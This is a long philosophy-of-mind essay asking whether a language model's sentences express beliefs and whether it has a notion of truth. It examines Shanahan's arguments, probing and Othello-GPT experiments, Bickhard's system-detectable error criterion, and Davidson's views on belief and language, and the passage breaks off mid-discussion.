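# Do a language model's propositions mean anything to the model itself, and does it have a notion of truth?

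## The claim that a language model's sentences are not beliefs

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible continuation is. Programs built around such networks answer questions in fluent declarative sentences, and philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether those sentences express anything the programs believe. Much of the discussion goes back to an example in Murray Shanahan's *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022). Alice asks Bob which country lies to the south of Rwanda, and he says he thinks it is Burundi. Because Bob often gets such things wrong, Alice puts the same question to BOT, a fictional question-answering program that contains a language model, and gets the same answer. She might now say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan thinks "know" has a different sense when applied to BOT than when applied to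 Bob.

His argument depends on the meanings of three ordinary words, "proposition", "assert" and "believe". A proposition is the content of a declarative sentence, which can be true or false. "Burundi is south of Rwanda" and its French translation express the same proposition. To assert a proposition is to put it forward as true, so that others can hold the speaker to it. To believe it is to take it to be true, and a belief guides what its holder says and does. For example, Bob believes that Burundi is south of Rwanda, so if he drives south out of Rwanda, he will expect a Burundian border post. When Bob says that Burundi is south of Rwanda, he also asserts it. BOT produces the same proposition in words, and the dispute is about whether it also asserts or believes it.

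### How BOT arrives at "Burundi"

The core of BOT is the trained network alone, which Shanahan calls the "bare-bones" model (the bare model, for short). Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) describe how it works in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. Software first cuts a text such as "The country to the south of Rwanda is" into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network turns each token into a long list of numbers, called activations, and passes the lists through a stack of layers, 60 of them in the model that Levinstein and Herrmann studied. Each layer recomputes a token's list from that list and the lists of earlier tokens, but not later ones, so only the last token's list can draw on the whole phrase. The network then uses the final layer's list for the last token to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary, written P(next token | tokens so far), and the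 bare model does nothing beyond this. In this example, "Burundi" should get a high probability.

Producing an answer requires more than the network. One loop picks a token according to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again until the reply is complete. An outer loop alternates between the user's messages and the replies. Even then the model may fail to answer, because a question followed directly by its answer is not a very common pattern in written text. A playscript with named speakers is much more common, so the developers put a hidden preamble before Alice's question. The preamble introduces a conversation between a user and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and gives a couple of sample exchanges, one of them about where Einstein was born. The network then predicts that agent's next line.

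A character of this kind is called a persona. Someone might attribute a belief about Burundi to any of three things: the bare model, the persona in whose voice it writes, or the LLM-based system, which is the model plus any loops, tools, memory or robot body that engineers have added. Shanahan's two best-known claims are about the bare model.

### Shanahan's argument

The first claim is that word sequences with the form of a proposition are "not special to the model itself in the way they are to us". The second is that the model "has no notion of truth or falsehood, properly speaking", because it lacks the means to use these concepts in anything like the way humans do.

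Shanahan compares three prompts. Asked to continue "The first person to walk on the Moon was", a model will probably produce "Neil Armstrong". It will say that Frodo Baggins returned to the Shire after the ring was destroyed, and it will follow "Twinkle, twinkle" with "little star". To a human reader, the first answer states a fact about the world, the second states a fact about a novel, and the third gives little more than the wording of a rhyme. The network ranks possible continuations in every case, so Shanahan infers that these differences don't exist at the level of what it does.

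He then allows that the model may at least know, in a thin sense, which words tend to follow which. But he argues that knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come after "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda, and that confusing the two is a category mistake. He uses a nursery rhyme to test this. A model may know in the thin sense that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle", but it makes no sense to say that it knows that twinkle twinkle little, because those words don't state anything that could be known.

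Shanahan holds that belief in the fullest sense requires a capacity to tell truth from falsehood, and that an essential part of this capacity is updating one's beliefs in the light of evidence from the world. Bob can check whether Burundi is where he says it is by looking it up, asking someone better informed, arguing with Alice or going there, and all of these depend on agreed criteria outside Bob. The bare model has no access to anything outside itself against which to check its words, so it has no beliefs. It may "encode" or "store" knowledge as an encyclopedia does, but to say that Wikipedia knew where Burundi was would be a figure of speech.

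The nursery rhyme shows that knowing the next word is different from knowing a fact, but not that whatever has one must lack the other. Alice, for instance, knows both the rhyme and the geography. To go further, Shanahan needs his premise that sequence prediction is all the bare model does "at a fundamental level". *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) names two ways to use that premise. In a superfluity argument, next-token prediction already explains why the model appears to assert things, so there is no need to attribute beliefs to it. In an exclusion argument, the way the model works rules beliefs out.

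Shanahan considers the suggestion that training might produce mechanisms in the network that deserve to be called knowledge or belief, if such mechanisms were the best way to predict text. He answers that the internal mechanisms, "whatever they are, cannot in themselves be sensitive to the truth" of the sequences the model predicts. This goes well beyond the two claims above, and it is the sentence in the paper most open to challenge.

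Levinstein and Herrmann call it a mistake to deny that a language model has beliefs just because its goal is to predict tokens. A system can use beliefs to reach a goal other than truth. An investor may care only about her returns, but she still relies on beliefs about companies to make money. Telling true from false could similarly be useful for predicting tokens. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) gives the example of a network that must predict the words of a physics textbook, which would do better with some internal grasp of physics.

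This argument refutes the claim that a language model cannot track truth, but it leaves open whether any actual model does. Levinstein and Herrmann acknowledge this. They grant that some environments put no pressure on a creature to form accurate beliefs, or any beliefs, and they conclude that the question is largely empirical. Training on text rewards true statements in some cases and untrue ones in others. A network that predicts Tolkien well has to put Frodo in the Shire. And according to *Language Without Propositions* (2026), large collections of text from before 2020 usually contained far more sentences calling Pluto the ninth planet than sentences calling it a dwarf planet, so a network trained on them could score well by repeating the outdated claim.

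Elsewhere in the same paper, Shanahan allowed that someone might reverse engineer a pure language model and discover an emergent mechanism whose steps are faithful to logic. If the model's internals could preserve truth from premise to conclusion, it is not obvious why their sensitivity to truth should be ruled out in advance. Presumably he would answer that logic is neutral about content. If all squirgles are splonky and Gilfred is a squirgle, then Gilfred is splonky, and this follows whether or not anyone has met a squirgle, but the truth of a claim about Burundi's location depends on where Burundi is. That is a fair reply, but it appeals to the model's lack of contact with the world. It is a separate question whether an internal state could vary with the truth of statements about Burundi because the training text did.

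### Two readings of "special"

The statement that propositions are not special to the model could be about processing or about significance. It could mean that the network processes "Burundi is south of Rwanda" the same way as a line of verse, or a true statement the same way as a false one, which researchers can check by looking at activations. Or it could mean that what a sentence states, and whether it is true, do not matter to the model. Meaning for the system itself, as opposed to its readers, is this second kind of significance, which some writers call reflexive significance. A difference in processing would not establish it, since a sorting machine sends letters to different bins according to their postcodes even though no letter matters to the machine.

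Shanahan's wording supports both readings. The remark that the distinctions are invisible at the level of what the model does sounds like a claim about processing. The phrase "in the way they are to us" sounds like a claim about significance, since propositions are special to people because people act on them and answer for them.

Roman Leventov, an early critic of the paper, disputed its description of the model's processing. Shanahan had allowed that the model knows which words follow which. Leventov replied that the model has its knowledge at the level of concepts, which exist in it as features, or recognizable patterns in its activations. The features for Rwanda, Burundi, country and south are connected in the right ways, and in his view this is what knowledge looks like in a language model. If he is right, that counts against the processing reading of Shanahan's claim, because the network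 has connected concepts for the Burundi sentence that it does not need for a memorized rhyme. It does not count against the significance reading, because a network could connect its Burundi and Rwanda features correctly without it mattering to the network whether the connection is correct. Leventov might not accept such a sharp division, since he thinks the grounding of symbols in the world is a matter of degree.

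Others deny that the features concern Burundi at all. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that because developers train a model from start to finish to predict tokens, any implicit beliefs it has are about statistical correlations between tokens. *How LLMs Might Think* (2026) reports a similar view from the philosophers Stoljar and Zhang, that the beliefs from which a model would reason are always about patterns of English tokens and never about the world. Both arguments infer what an internal state is about from what the training rewarded. The investor is a counterexample to that inference too, because the market rewards her with money but her beliefs are about companies.

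### Three relations to truth

"No notion of truth" is as elastic as "special". At least three different things could be missing.

The most modest notion of truth is truth tracking. A system tracks truth if it has an internal state that varies with whether a statement is true, much as a fuel gauge varies with the level in the tank. Having truth as a standard is more demanding, because it means treating falsehood as an error to be corrected. If the gauge sticks at "full", the driver, not the gauge, treats the wrong reading as a mistake. Having the concept of truth means being able to think that something one believes may be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Primitivist Theories of Truth* gives the example of someone who uses the concept by wondering whether most of the statements in a late-night infomercial are true. The property of being true is distinct from the concept, and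 BOT's sentence about Burundi has that property whatever BOT is like inside.

*Language Without Propositions* contrasts the language model with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true. According to the paper, the bullshitter understands the norm of truth but is indifferent to it, whereas a model has no concept of truth and so cannot disregard it.

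Shanahan moves between all three. When he writes of a "notion" of truth and of exercising concepts, he means the concept. When he asks for updating in the light of evidence, he is describing a standard. "Sensitive to the truth" is tracking. This matters for how much a given finding can do to his position. Should a network turn out to track truth, the "cannot" sentence is false, yet his denial of belief could stand, because that denial rests on the lack of any means of checking and correcting. (He sets his point apart from a similar argument by Donald Davidson, who questioned whether a creature without language can have beliefs. Shanahan starts from something that already produces sentences and asks what more it needs.)

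Two techniques for studying the inside of a network mainly provide evidence about tracking. The first uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property from activations. To build a probe for truth, they run a few thousand statements labelled true or false through a model, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" (true) and "Rome is the name of a country" (false). They record the activations at the last word of each statement and adjust the classifier until its output, a number between 0 and 1, fits the labels. They then test it on statements about a new subject. If true and false statements separate along a single direction in the space of activations, researchers call that direction a truth direction. In the second technique, steering, they add a chosen direction to the activations while the model processes a text and observe how the output changes.

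A successful probe is evidence that a model tracks truth, provided the probe hasn't just found something that accompanied truth in the examples; the probes that Levinstein and Herrmann tested did poorly on simple negations. Steering can show that the model's output depends on the state in question. Neither method settles whether anything in the system treats a falsehood as an error, and Levinstein and Herrmann concede a related gap in their own reply. A sceptic could accept that a model tracks something like truth and still deny that its representation can be true or false about the world.

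### From the bare model to a robot

Shanahan has never ruled out that some system built on a language model could have beliefs. He places such systems on a scale, with the bare model at the bottom. The bare model is a passive function, and he thinks it makes no sense to say that it believes anything. One step up is a simple dialogue agent, such as BOT. He thinks the idea of belief at least makes sense here, because the system does something and exchanges messages with a user, but he still concludes that it has no beliefs. *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (Shanahan, 2024) gives the example of a pot that may or may not be full of water. A person who is asked about the pot can walk over, look in and report back, which a dialogue agent cannot do. For him, the word "belief" has its original setting in finding something out and then speaking and acting differently.

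Tools and images bring a system closer to having beliefs. The 2022 version of *Talking about Large Language Models* asks whether it would be enough for a system to consult Wikipedia regularly and correct its output, and answers mostly by warning how different such a system is from Alice. The journal version, published in February 2024, also concedes that consulting outside sources gives a dialogue system a form of access to an external reality. This makes "belief" "a little less misleading", because one could expect the system to look for evidence and change its answer accordingly. Many systems now search the web or run code.

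He treats images with more suspicion. A model that labels a photograph "dog" may be responding to a kennel in the picture instead of the dog. He argues that the model's words are correlated with the image, whereas human talk about the world is causally related to it. He would find it less problematic to attribute beliefs to a system that formed hypotheses about an image, verified them and then retrained itself to stop making the false ones.

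Systems with physical or simulated bodies are at the top of the scale. Shanahan's example from 2022 is SayCan, a robot controller. When a user asks the robot to clear up a spill, the language model proposes actions such as finding a sponge and scores each for usefulness. A separate perception module uses the robot's sensors to estimate whether each action is feasible at that moment, and the robot attempts the action with the best combined score. Shanahan remained cautious even about this system, because the language model had learned from text alone and the robot's use of language was very limited. In a 2023 summary also titled *Talking About Large Language Models*, he wrote "We're not there yet", but added that with more progress of this kind the caveats might eventually become unnecessary.

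### Words and metaphysics

Many readers took Shanahan's 2022 paper to say that a chatbot is just a next-token predictor and therefore cannot believe anything. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, cite him as stating that view explicitly, and reply that a thing's function can change when its makers start improving it for a new use. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers started to improve it as a toy. WD-40 is still a water displacer, even though many people use it as a lubricant, because nobody seems to have redesigned it for that. They argue that language models resemble Play-Doh, since developers go on to train them to answer questions and give advice. In 2022, Shanahan did not think this further training changed much. He wrote that the result is still a model of the distribution of tokens in human language,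 slightly skewed towards what raters approve of.

In November 2024 he rejected the reductionist reading. He wrote that he follows the later Wittgenstein in asking how people use words, and that he dislikes claims about what things "are" when "are" is meant metaphysically. By "LLMs do not literally have beliefs" he meant only that the word "belief" is not always appropriate for what a language model says, even where it would be appropriate for a person who said the same thing. He regretted writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction, and would now write "cast as".

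The clarification makes the position easier to defend, and also more open to evidence about whole systems. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, could predict the answers of highly capable models to varied prompts quite well from a single inferred degree of belief. If the word "belief" belongs where it helps to predict and make sense of behaviour, this result gives some support for applying it to these models. Shanahan could reply that the word belongs primarily to the behaviour of embodied creatures, and that answering prompts is only a small part of behaviour.

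But Shanahan's 2022 claim that internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth is about what goes on inside a network, not about usage. His disclaimer covers his uses of "really", "literally" and "just", and the sentence making this claim contains none of them. He kept that sentence word for word in the journal version, and the clarification does not mention it.

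## What would give a sentence meaning for the system itself

On the significance reading, Shanahan's first claim is that neither what a sentence states nor whether it is true matters to the model that writes it. He did not explain in general what would make a proposition matter to anything. Other philosophers have tried to, and several of them start by asking where a sentence gets its meaning.

A photocopier that copies Bob's letter about Burundi prints meaningful sentences. They are about Burundi because Bob's were, and they mean nothing to the photocopier. Philosophers call this kind of meaning derived and contrast it with original or intrinsic meaning, which a state has without getting it from something else. *Going Whole Hog* (Cappelen and Dever, 2025) discusses an example from John Searle. The French sentence "j'ai grand soif" means that the speaker is very thirsty only because French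 speakers use it that way, but a thirsty person's desire for a drink is about drinking regardless of how anyone else interprets it.

In 2024 Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald asked whether language models are more like libraries or librarians. A library holds meaningful text but doesn't believe any of it. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report that Lederman and Mahowald use "bibliotechnism" for the view that a model's words have meaning only because they inherit it from the human writing in the training data. On this view, BOT's word "Burundi" would refer to Burundi because it already did in the atlases and news reports BOT learned from.

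One difficulty for this view is that models seem to introduce new names. A model that draws a picture out of keyboard characters can name a part of the picture, and that name can't get its reference from earlier use because nobody has used it for that part before. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the model may have the intention that naming requires, if attributing beliefs and intentions to it gives the most tractable explanation of its behaviour. Pepp, whom Millière and Buckner also discuss, thinks a more primitive ability to have a particular object in mind might be enough. On either answer, the evidence to look for is a model that coins a name, keeps applying it to the same thing and objects when a user misapplies it. It would be hard to keep describing such a model as a library.

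But whether a meaning is borrowed is a poor guide to whether it matters to the borrower. Cappelen and Dever describe Alex, who thinks that quarks come in three colours. She can think this only because she has learned other people's words, so the content of her thought looks derived. They conclude that derived meaning cannot stop a language model from having beliefs. One can accept the example without accepting that conclusion. Alex may care a great deal whether quarks come in three colours if she has a physics exam tomorrow.

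### Content inside the network

A photocopier also has no internal state that is about Burundi. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models do have internal states that are about things. They take the leading theories of what makes a mental state about something and match each theory's conditions to experimental results.

Their main example is Othello-GPT, a network that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. The network learned to produce legal moves. Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or blank, and the probes were wrong only 1.7% of the time. The activations therefore meet an informational condition, under which a state can represent something only if it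 carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire.

A causal condition also requires the state to help produce the system's behavior. The probe might have computed the board position from a record of the moves, while the network never used a representation of the board. To rule this out, the researchers edited the activations to represent a different piece on one square. The network's predictions changed to match the edited board and included some moves that were illegal on the real one.

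On structural theories, a system's states represent things only if the relations among the states mirror the relations among the things, as distances on a map mirror distances on the ground. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 small grids of zeros containing a single 1, with examples naming the direction of the 1. After seeing only northerly and easterly examples, the model could name southerly and westerly directions. In a study closer to the Burundi case, Gurnee and Tegmark used probes to recover the real-world locations of places from the activations of the Llama-2 models, which had learned from text alone.

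According to teleosemantic theories, what an internal state represents depends on the history of its selection. A toad's brain state represents small, dark, moving objects because toads with such states caught more flies, and natural selection preserved the states for that reason. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training is a similar kind of selection, because it retains the weights that reduce prediction error. They don't think it matters to the theory that mutations are random while adjustments to weights are not.

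They also acknowledge negative results: some researchers think Othello-GPT gets from the board to a move by thousands of one-off rules, which might make its behaviour look less psychological. Still, their case makes it plausible that a model could have a state with the content that Burundi is south of Rwanda.

Millière and Buckner point out that probing and editing cannot by themselves show that a state can be incorrect. Showing this also requires a theory of what the state is supposed to carry information about. Training might determine what that is, as Goldstein and Levinstein believe, but training to predict the next token may give a state only the function of tracking text. Mollo and Millière propose that later training on human preferences could give some states the function of tracking the world.

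Given such a theory, researchers can look for mistakes inside a model. Suppose a model writes a plural verb after a singular subject. If a probe classifies the subject as plural, and shifting the activations towards "singular" corrects the verb, this is some evidence that the model had represented the subject's number wrongly. In this case, though, the researchers find the mistake, rather than the model itself.

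### Errors that the system itself can detect

Mark Bickhard, a philosopher at Lehigh University, considers this a decisive shortcoming. In *Interaction and Representation*, he starts from the widely accepted idea that a state represents something only if it could be in error. He argues that a state represents something for the system that has it, and not just for a designer or an observer, only if it can be true or false for that system. The system must itself therefore be able, at least potentially, to detect the error. Bickhard calls this the criterion of system-detectable error.

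His second argument for the criterion depends less on the phrase "for the system". Animals correct their behaviour when it goes wrong and learn from their mistakes. They could do neither without a way of detecting that they were mistaken, so a theory of representation that rules out such detection must be false.

Bickhard applies the criterion to the theories on which Goldstein and Levinstein later relied. On Ruth Millikan's teleosemantic theory, a frog that snaps at a pebble has made an error, because the state that made it snap has the evolutionary function of representing flies. But the frog knows nothing about its ancestors, so it cannot use their history to detect the error. Jerry Fodor's theory has the same problem. If a horse on a dark night sets off an animal's "cow" state, Fodor counts this as an error because horses would not set off the state if cows did not, but cows would still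 set it off if horses did not. The animal cannot check this either. In both cases, only an outside observer could detect the error.

The Othello experiment has the same limitation. When Li and colleagues edited a square, they knew the state was wrong because they had changed it themselves. The list of moves was still in the network's input, so some part of the network could in principle have responded to the mismatch between them and the edited board. Such a response would begin to provide the evidence Bickhard asks for. The change in the predicted moves shows only that the network used the edited state.

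Bickhard's own theory begins with action. A frog that sees a fly has an internal indication that it can flick its tongue and that doing so will lead to a certain internal state. The outcome has to be internal because, if the frog had to represent an outcome in the world, the theory would be explaining representation by representation. The indication presupposes things about the surroundings, such as that there is a fly in front of the frog and not a pebble. If the frog flicks its tongue and the indicated state does not follow, at least one of these presuppositions was false. The failure happens inside the frog and can change what it does next. In *Interactivism*, Bickhard describes such an indication as "falsified for the organism itself".

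In *How to Build a Machine with Emergent Representational Content*, Bickhard argues that training the neural networks of his day sets up correspondences between their activations and things in the environment, but that only a user, designer or observer knows of them. He wrote this long before large language models, and whether a language model meets his criterion depends on how people use it.

A bare model might wrongly give "Tanzania" the highest probability after "The country to the south of Rwanda is". Once that word is in the text, nothing arrives to show that the prediction was wrong, because the next token also comes from the model's own probabilities. The case is less clear when the model is reading text that a person wrote. It may predict "Tanzania" and then receive "Burundi", and the network could carry forward some trace of the failed prediction, which researchers could look for.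 But the prediction was about the text, so a model that correctly predicted "Burundi" would show the same kind of trace if the writer had mistakenly put "Uganda".

During training, a program compares the network's probabilities with the token that came next and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Whether the system detects its own error depends on where one draws its boundary, since the training program, rather than the network, makes the comparison. Someone who counts the two as one system can say that it detects errors and learns from them. But these errors are departures from the text, whether or not the text is true. Once the developers freeze the weights and put the model to use, it has no access to its training, just as the frog has no access to its ancestors.

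An agent that runs its own code comes closest to the frog. Suppose a system built on a language model writes a function to sort dates and runs a test, which fails. The error message goes into the model's input, and the system rewrites the function. The failure of its own action has changed what it does next, without anyone pointing out the mistake.

The system may not have expected the test to pass. Programmers sometimes run a test they know will fail, to make sure that it can, and the failure then contradicts no expectation. Researchers could check whether an agent had an expectation by giving it the same error message after steps that pointed to success and after steps that pointed to failure, and comparing what it does next. A positive result would show that the agent can be wrong about sorting dates, but not that it can be wrong about Burundi. This ability would also depend on the model,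 loop and test together, because without the test the same model could write the same faulty function and nothing would detect the fault.

More generally, the criterion seems too easy to meet. Many gas boilers shut down and display a fault code if their sensor finds no flame a few seconds after ignition. The controller is set up for a certain outcome, registers that it has not occurred and changes what it does, yet few people would say that the flame's absence matters to the boiler. Bickhard could accept that representation begins at about this level, but also holds that the norms behind an indication come from functions, and that functions arise only in certain processes far from thermodynamic equilibrium. These include living bodies, which last only as long as they exchange energy and matter with their surroundings. A frog that catches nothing but pebbles starves, whereas a coding agent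 comes to no obvious harm when its programs fail. If Bickhard's account of functions is part of the test, the agent may fail it after all.

### Giving a damn

John Haugeland wrote, "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn." Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland's understanding*, applies this idea to large language models, drawing on Haugeland's 1979 essay "Understanding Natural Language" and on Martin Heidegger. He takes giving a damn to involve care and the capacity to take responsibility, and he argues from his reading of Haugeland that there can be no understanding without them. He rejects what he calls additive theories, on which a model could understand the sentence about Burundi without caring about it.

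In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, Brian Cantwell Smith developed Haugeland's idea into a contrast between reckoning and judgment. Reckoning is the kind of calculation computers excel at. Judgment requires a system to engage with the world and take it to be the way the system represents it. The system must be able to tell its representations from the things they represent, and must defer to the things when the two don't match.

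Suppose a delivery service's software has two maps, one with Burundi south of Rwanda and one with Burundi north of it. The software could restore consistency by deleting the older map. Smith would want the system to take the disagreement to mean that at least one map is wrong about a real place, and then try to find out which. Researchers could test for this, but a positive result would not settle the matter, because a programmer could write a rule that sends the software to check whenever two maps disagree. Smith wants a commitment to the world that holds in situations for which nobody wrote a rule, and it is hard to say how much good behaviour in new situations would establish one.

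### Respect for the listener

Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, looks for care in conversation by asking whether a language model can tell people things in the way that they tell things to each other. A defender of chatbots might concede that models have no beliefs or intentions, and so do not strictly assert anything, but insist that they do something just as good, which Almotahari calls quasi-assertion. Freiman and Miller, whom he quotes, give the example of an airport loudspeaker announcement, which they think informs passengers in the same way whether a person or a computer makes it.

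Almotahari thinks this fallback fails. When Bob tells Alice something and all goes well, he takes account of what she wants from the conversation and speaks accordingly, a disposition Almotahari calls discursive respect. In a joint undertaking, someone who receives this respect and does not return it is free riding. So Alice owes Bob an explanation or an apology if she walks off while he is mid-sentence, but she owes a chatbot nothing if she closes the browser tab while it is answering her. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for her, because otherwise she would owe it some in return.

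He then poses a dilemma for the defender. If quasi-assertion depends on cooperation, as assertion does, present-day models can't do it either. If it doesn't, it is a different way of passing on knowledge, and a model is more like a reliable clock than like Bob. So a model produces at most quasi-assertions of this second kind, which lack the feature that made them seem as good as assertions.

The argument's weakest step is inferring what the chatbot lacks from what Alice owes it. She may owe it nothing because she cannot hurt it. Almotahari nearly says this when he suggests that people owe discursive respect to those whom disrespect could harm, for example by making them "feel small". But he defines discursive respect as a disposition to take the other person's goal properly into account and act on it, and a system might have something very like that disposition without being vulnerable to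 harm. He would answer that an attitude which creates no obligation is not the same attitude. In that case his argument shows that users cannot wrong models, not that models ignore what their users want. He was writing about models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, but better answers alone would not exempt more capable models from the argument.

### Arguing from what models lack

Cappelen and Dever object to this general type of argument, that a model cannot have some feature because it lacks something the feature requires. They call it the Game of Lacks. For example, Butlin and Viebahn argue that a model cannot assert anything because nobody can sanction it, and that nobody can sanction it because nothing is good or bad for it.

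One reply is that a speaker doesn't need what the model lacks, and Cappelen and Dever test this by looking for people who lack it too. Almotahari anticipates the objection, saying that very young children who cannot yet cooperate in conversation make assertions only in a looser, everyday sense. This protects his thesis about assertion, but when a small child says that the dog is outside, the sentence surely means something to the child. So speakers can fail to make assertions in Almotahari's sense and still say things that mean something to them.

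The other reply is that the supposedly missing feature is necessary, but the model has it. If a detective has a signed confession and then learns that the murderer must have owned a gun, she can conclude that the suspect owned one. Likewise, Cappelen and Dever say, anyone can observe that ChatGPT answers questions, so if answering questions requires understanding, ChatGPT understands. The detective's reasoning works because the confession is good evidence whether or not she knows about the gun. The observation about ChatGPT is less independent of the conclusion. ChatGPT plainly answers questions in an undemanding sense of "answer", but a sceptic will deny that this requires understanding or care. If "answer" is meant in a more demanding sense, it is still in dispute whether ChatGPT answers questions.

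Cappelen and Dever appeal to goals to argue that things can be good or bad for a model. They say that ChatGPT wants to answer questions, and that deleting it or training it on misinformation could thwart this want. Their default assumption is that its "life" would then go less well. They also quote a list of wants that Claude gave when asked, which includes wanting to correct its mistakes. The list is weak evidence, because a network trained on human writing and then rewarded for being helpful could produce it without wanting anything. The argument from goals is better, but it assumes that failure is bad for whatever has the goal. An old chess program has the goal of checkmate in some sense, and it is hard to believe that losing is bad for it. Cappelen and Dever could reply that such a program is too narrow and inflexible to have real goals, much as they say that the early chatbot ELIZA only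 simulated its apparent abilities. They would then need to explain why greater flexibility makes failure bad for a system, when it might just make the system better at avoiding failure.

A state can be about something without mattering to the system that has it. If Goldstein and Levinstein are right, Othello-GPT has states that are about the squares of a board, but it is hard to see how getting a square wrong could matter to it. Conversely, a drought is bad for a lawn, but the lawn has no state that represents water. People also have beliefs that don't matter to them. Alice may have a belief about where Burundi is and not care whether it is right. But if she takes a job driving lorries out of Rwanda, the same belief will help to decide whether she reaches her destination, and she will find out and mind if it is wrong.

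Researchers could give an LLM-based system a map with Burundi in the wrong place, let it direct a lorry, and see whether the failed journey changes what it later says about Burundi and how it plans other journeys. The result would depend on how stable the system's behaviour is, which Goldstein and Levinstein regard as an open question. They note that a user sets an agent's goals, and that current agents start each session with no memory of earlier ones, so the system may lose what it learned from one journey before the next. Giving it a memory might solve that problem, but would not show that it minded failing, because a system could correct its map after every failed journey without having anything at stake in whether the lorry arrived.

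## What it would take to have a standard of truth

A routing system that corrects its map after a failed journey treats the old map as an error, at least in the sense that it stops relying on it. Donald Davidson would still have denied that the system had beliefs. He thought that having a belief requires having the concept of belief, and with it the idea that a belief can be false. Other philosophers require less. Some require the system's states to be of a kind that ought to be true, while others require only that the states vary with the truth and guide what the system does.

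### Belief and the concept of belief

In *Triangulation Triangulated*, Ludwig (2011) sets out the argument of Davidson's essay "Rational Animals". Davidson's first premise is that all propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or fearing that something is so, need a background of beliefs. For example, Bob can't want to visit Burundi unless he believes there is such a place. The other two premises are that having a belief requires the concept of belief, and that having this concept requires language. Together, the premises imply that a creature without language has no propositional attitudes.

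The second premise needs the most support, and Davidson argues for it with an example about surprise. Notes from the Wired, a blog, retells his example of a man who believes he has a coin in his pocket, feels for it and finds none. The man is surprised, but he wouldn't have been if he had held no view about the coin. According to Davidson, his surprise involves noticing a contrast between what he believed and what turned out to be true, which requires a belief about a belief. The example connects only surprise with the concept of belief. To connect belief itself with that concept, Davidson also has to assume that any believer can be surprised, which is plausible enough.

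For the third premise, Davidson turns to conversation. He claims in *Indeterminism and Antirealism* that without communication "there would be nothing on which to base the idea of being wrong", or of being right. In a companion essay, he describes someone who points at a bird, asks what it is and is told that it is a cormorant. Both people are reacting to the bird and to each other, and the teacher's reactions give the learner a standard for being right or wrong. A small child learns to make sounds that adults reward, such as "dog", before it can distinguish what someone believes from what is the case. Davidson thinks the child acquires that distinction through exchanges of this kind. He calls the process triangulation, after the triangle formed by two creatures and the world they share.

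In "Rational Animals", Davidson declined to say whether computers could be rational. BOT produces language, but Ludwig reports that Davidson required the capacity both to speak a language and to interpret other speakers. When Alice asks BOT about Burundi, there is no object that both of them can perceive and respond to. A system with a camera comes closer. Alice could point her phone at a bird, hear "cormorant", reply that it is a shag and get a corrected answer. For this to be triangulation, the system would have to take her reply as a reaction to the same bird, rather than just as more text to continue. It is hard to say what behaviour would settle whether it does.

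The standard objection is that animals and infants have beliefs without language. *Davidson's Master Argument* develops it by asking what "the concept of belief" means. It might include the ability to attribute a false belief to somebody else. On the classic tests, children acquire this ability at about four. Yet children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", and it is very hard to deny that they think so. On this reading, they have beliefs without the concept of belief, so the second premise is false. Some newer experiments seem to find the ability in infants who cannot yet talk. If they are right, the concept does not require language, and the third premise is false instead.

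Davidson probably had something more modest in mind, a grasp that the world can differ from how one takes it to be. He seems to mean the same thing by the concept of objective truth, which he treats as a condition of belief in both "Thought and Talk" and "Rational Animals". The objection to this version draws on an experiment in which Karen Wynn showed five-month-old infants a toy, put it behind a screen, added a second toy and then lowered the screen. The infants looked longer when there was only one toy than when there were two. Monkeys also look longer at outcomes that violate their expectations. If surprise is enough to show that a creature has the concept of objective truth, then creatures without language have that concept.

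On an intermediate reading, the concept involves attributing mental states to others. Low-ranking primates that go for food only when a dominant male can't see it appear to do some of this without language. *Davidson's Master Argument* leaves open whether attributing beliefs in particular requires language. It also criticizes triangulation itself, because two creatures could respond jointly to an object without speaking, and because I must already regard you as part of the external world before your reactions can teach me that there is one.

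Wynn's result may show less than the objection needs, because an infant could look longer at a scene that doesn't match what it expected without having any thought about its expectation. A language model can give a low probability to the word that comes next, and this alone doesn't show that it has a concept of truth. But if Davidson's defenders say that the infant's reaction isn't real surprise, they also have to say that a one-year-old who crawls behind the sofa after a ball doesn't believe the ball is there. It seems easier to give up the second premise. A model could then lack the concept of truth, as Shanahan says the bare model does, and still have beliefs.

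### Truth as the standard of correctness for belief

Suppose a child believes a ball is behind the sofa when it is under the table. The child's belief is false and therefore defective, even if the child has no opinions about belief. Many philosophers think that being defective when false is part of what makes a state a belief, and they sum this up in the slogan that belief aims at truth.

Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues contrast belief with imagination in *Are Language Models Rational?* (2024). If I'm not the head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that I am, but believing it would be defective, even if the belief made me more confident in the kitchen. Both states represent the same thing, so representing the world is not enough for belief. Carrying information is not enough either, since tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife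 without being beliefs about it.

Hofweber and colleagues then grant that a language model's internal states represent the world, and ask whether truth is the standard for any of them. They first consider a model that has only been pre-trained, that is, trained to predict text. Such a model is supposed to match the probabilities in its training data, and its internal states are good or bad according to how well they help it do that. This holds even if the network has built a model of the world to predict better. A simple but inaccurate picture of the world might predict the text best, and a network that used it would be serving its purpose. An internal state would not be defective just because it was false, so it would not be a belief. For a similar reason, they think that a pre-trained model need not be consistent, since the text it learns from contains many contradictions, unlike the world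 people learn from.

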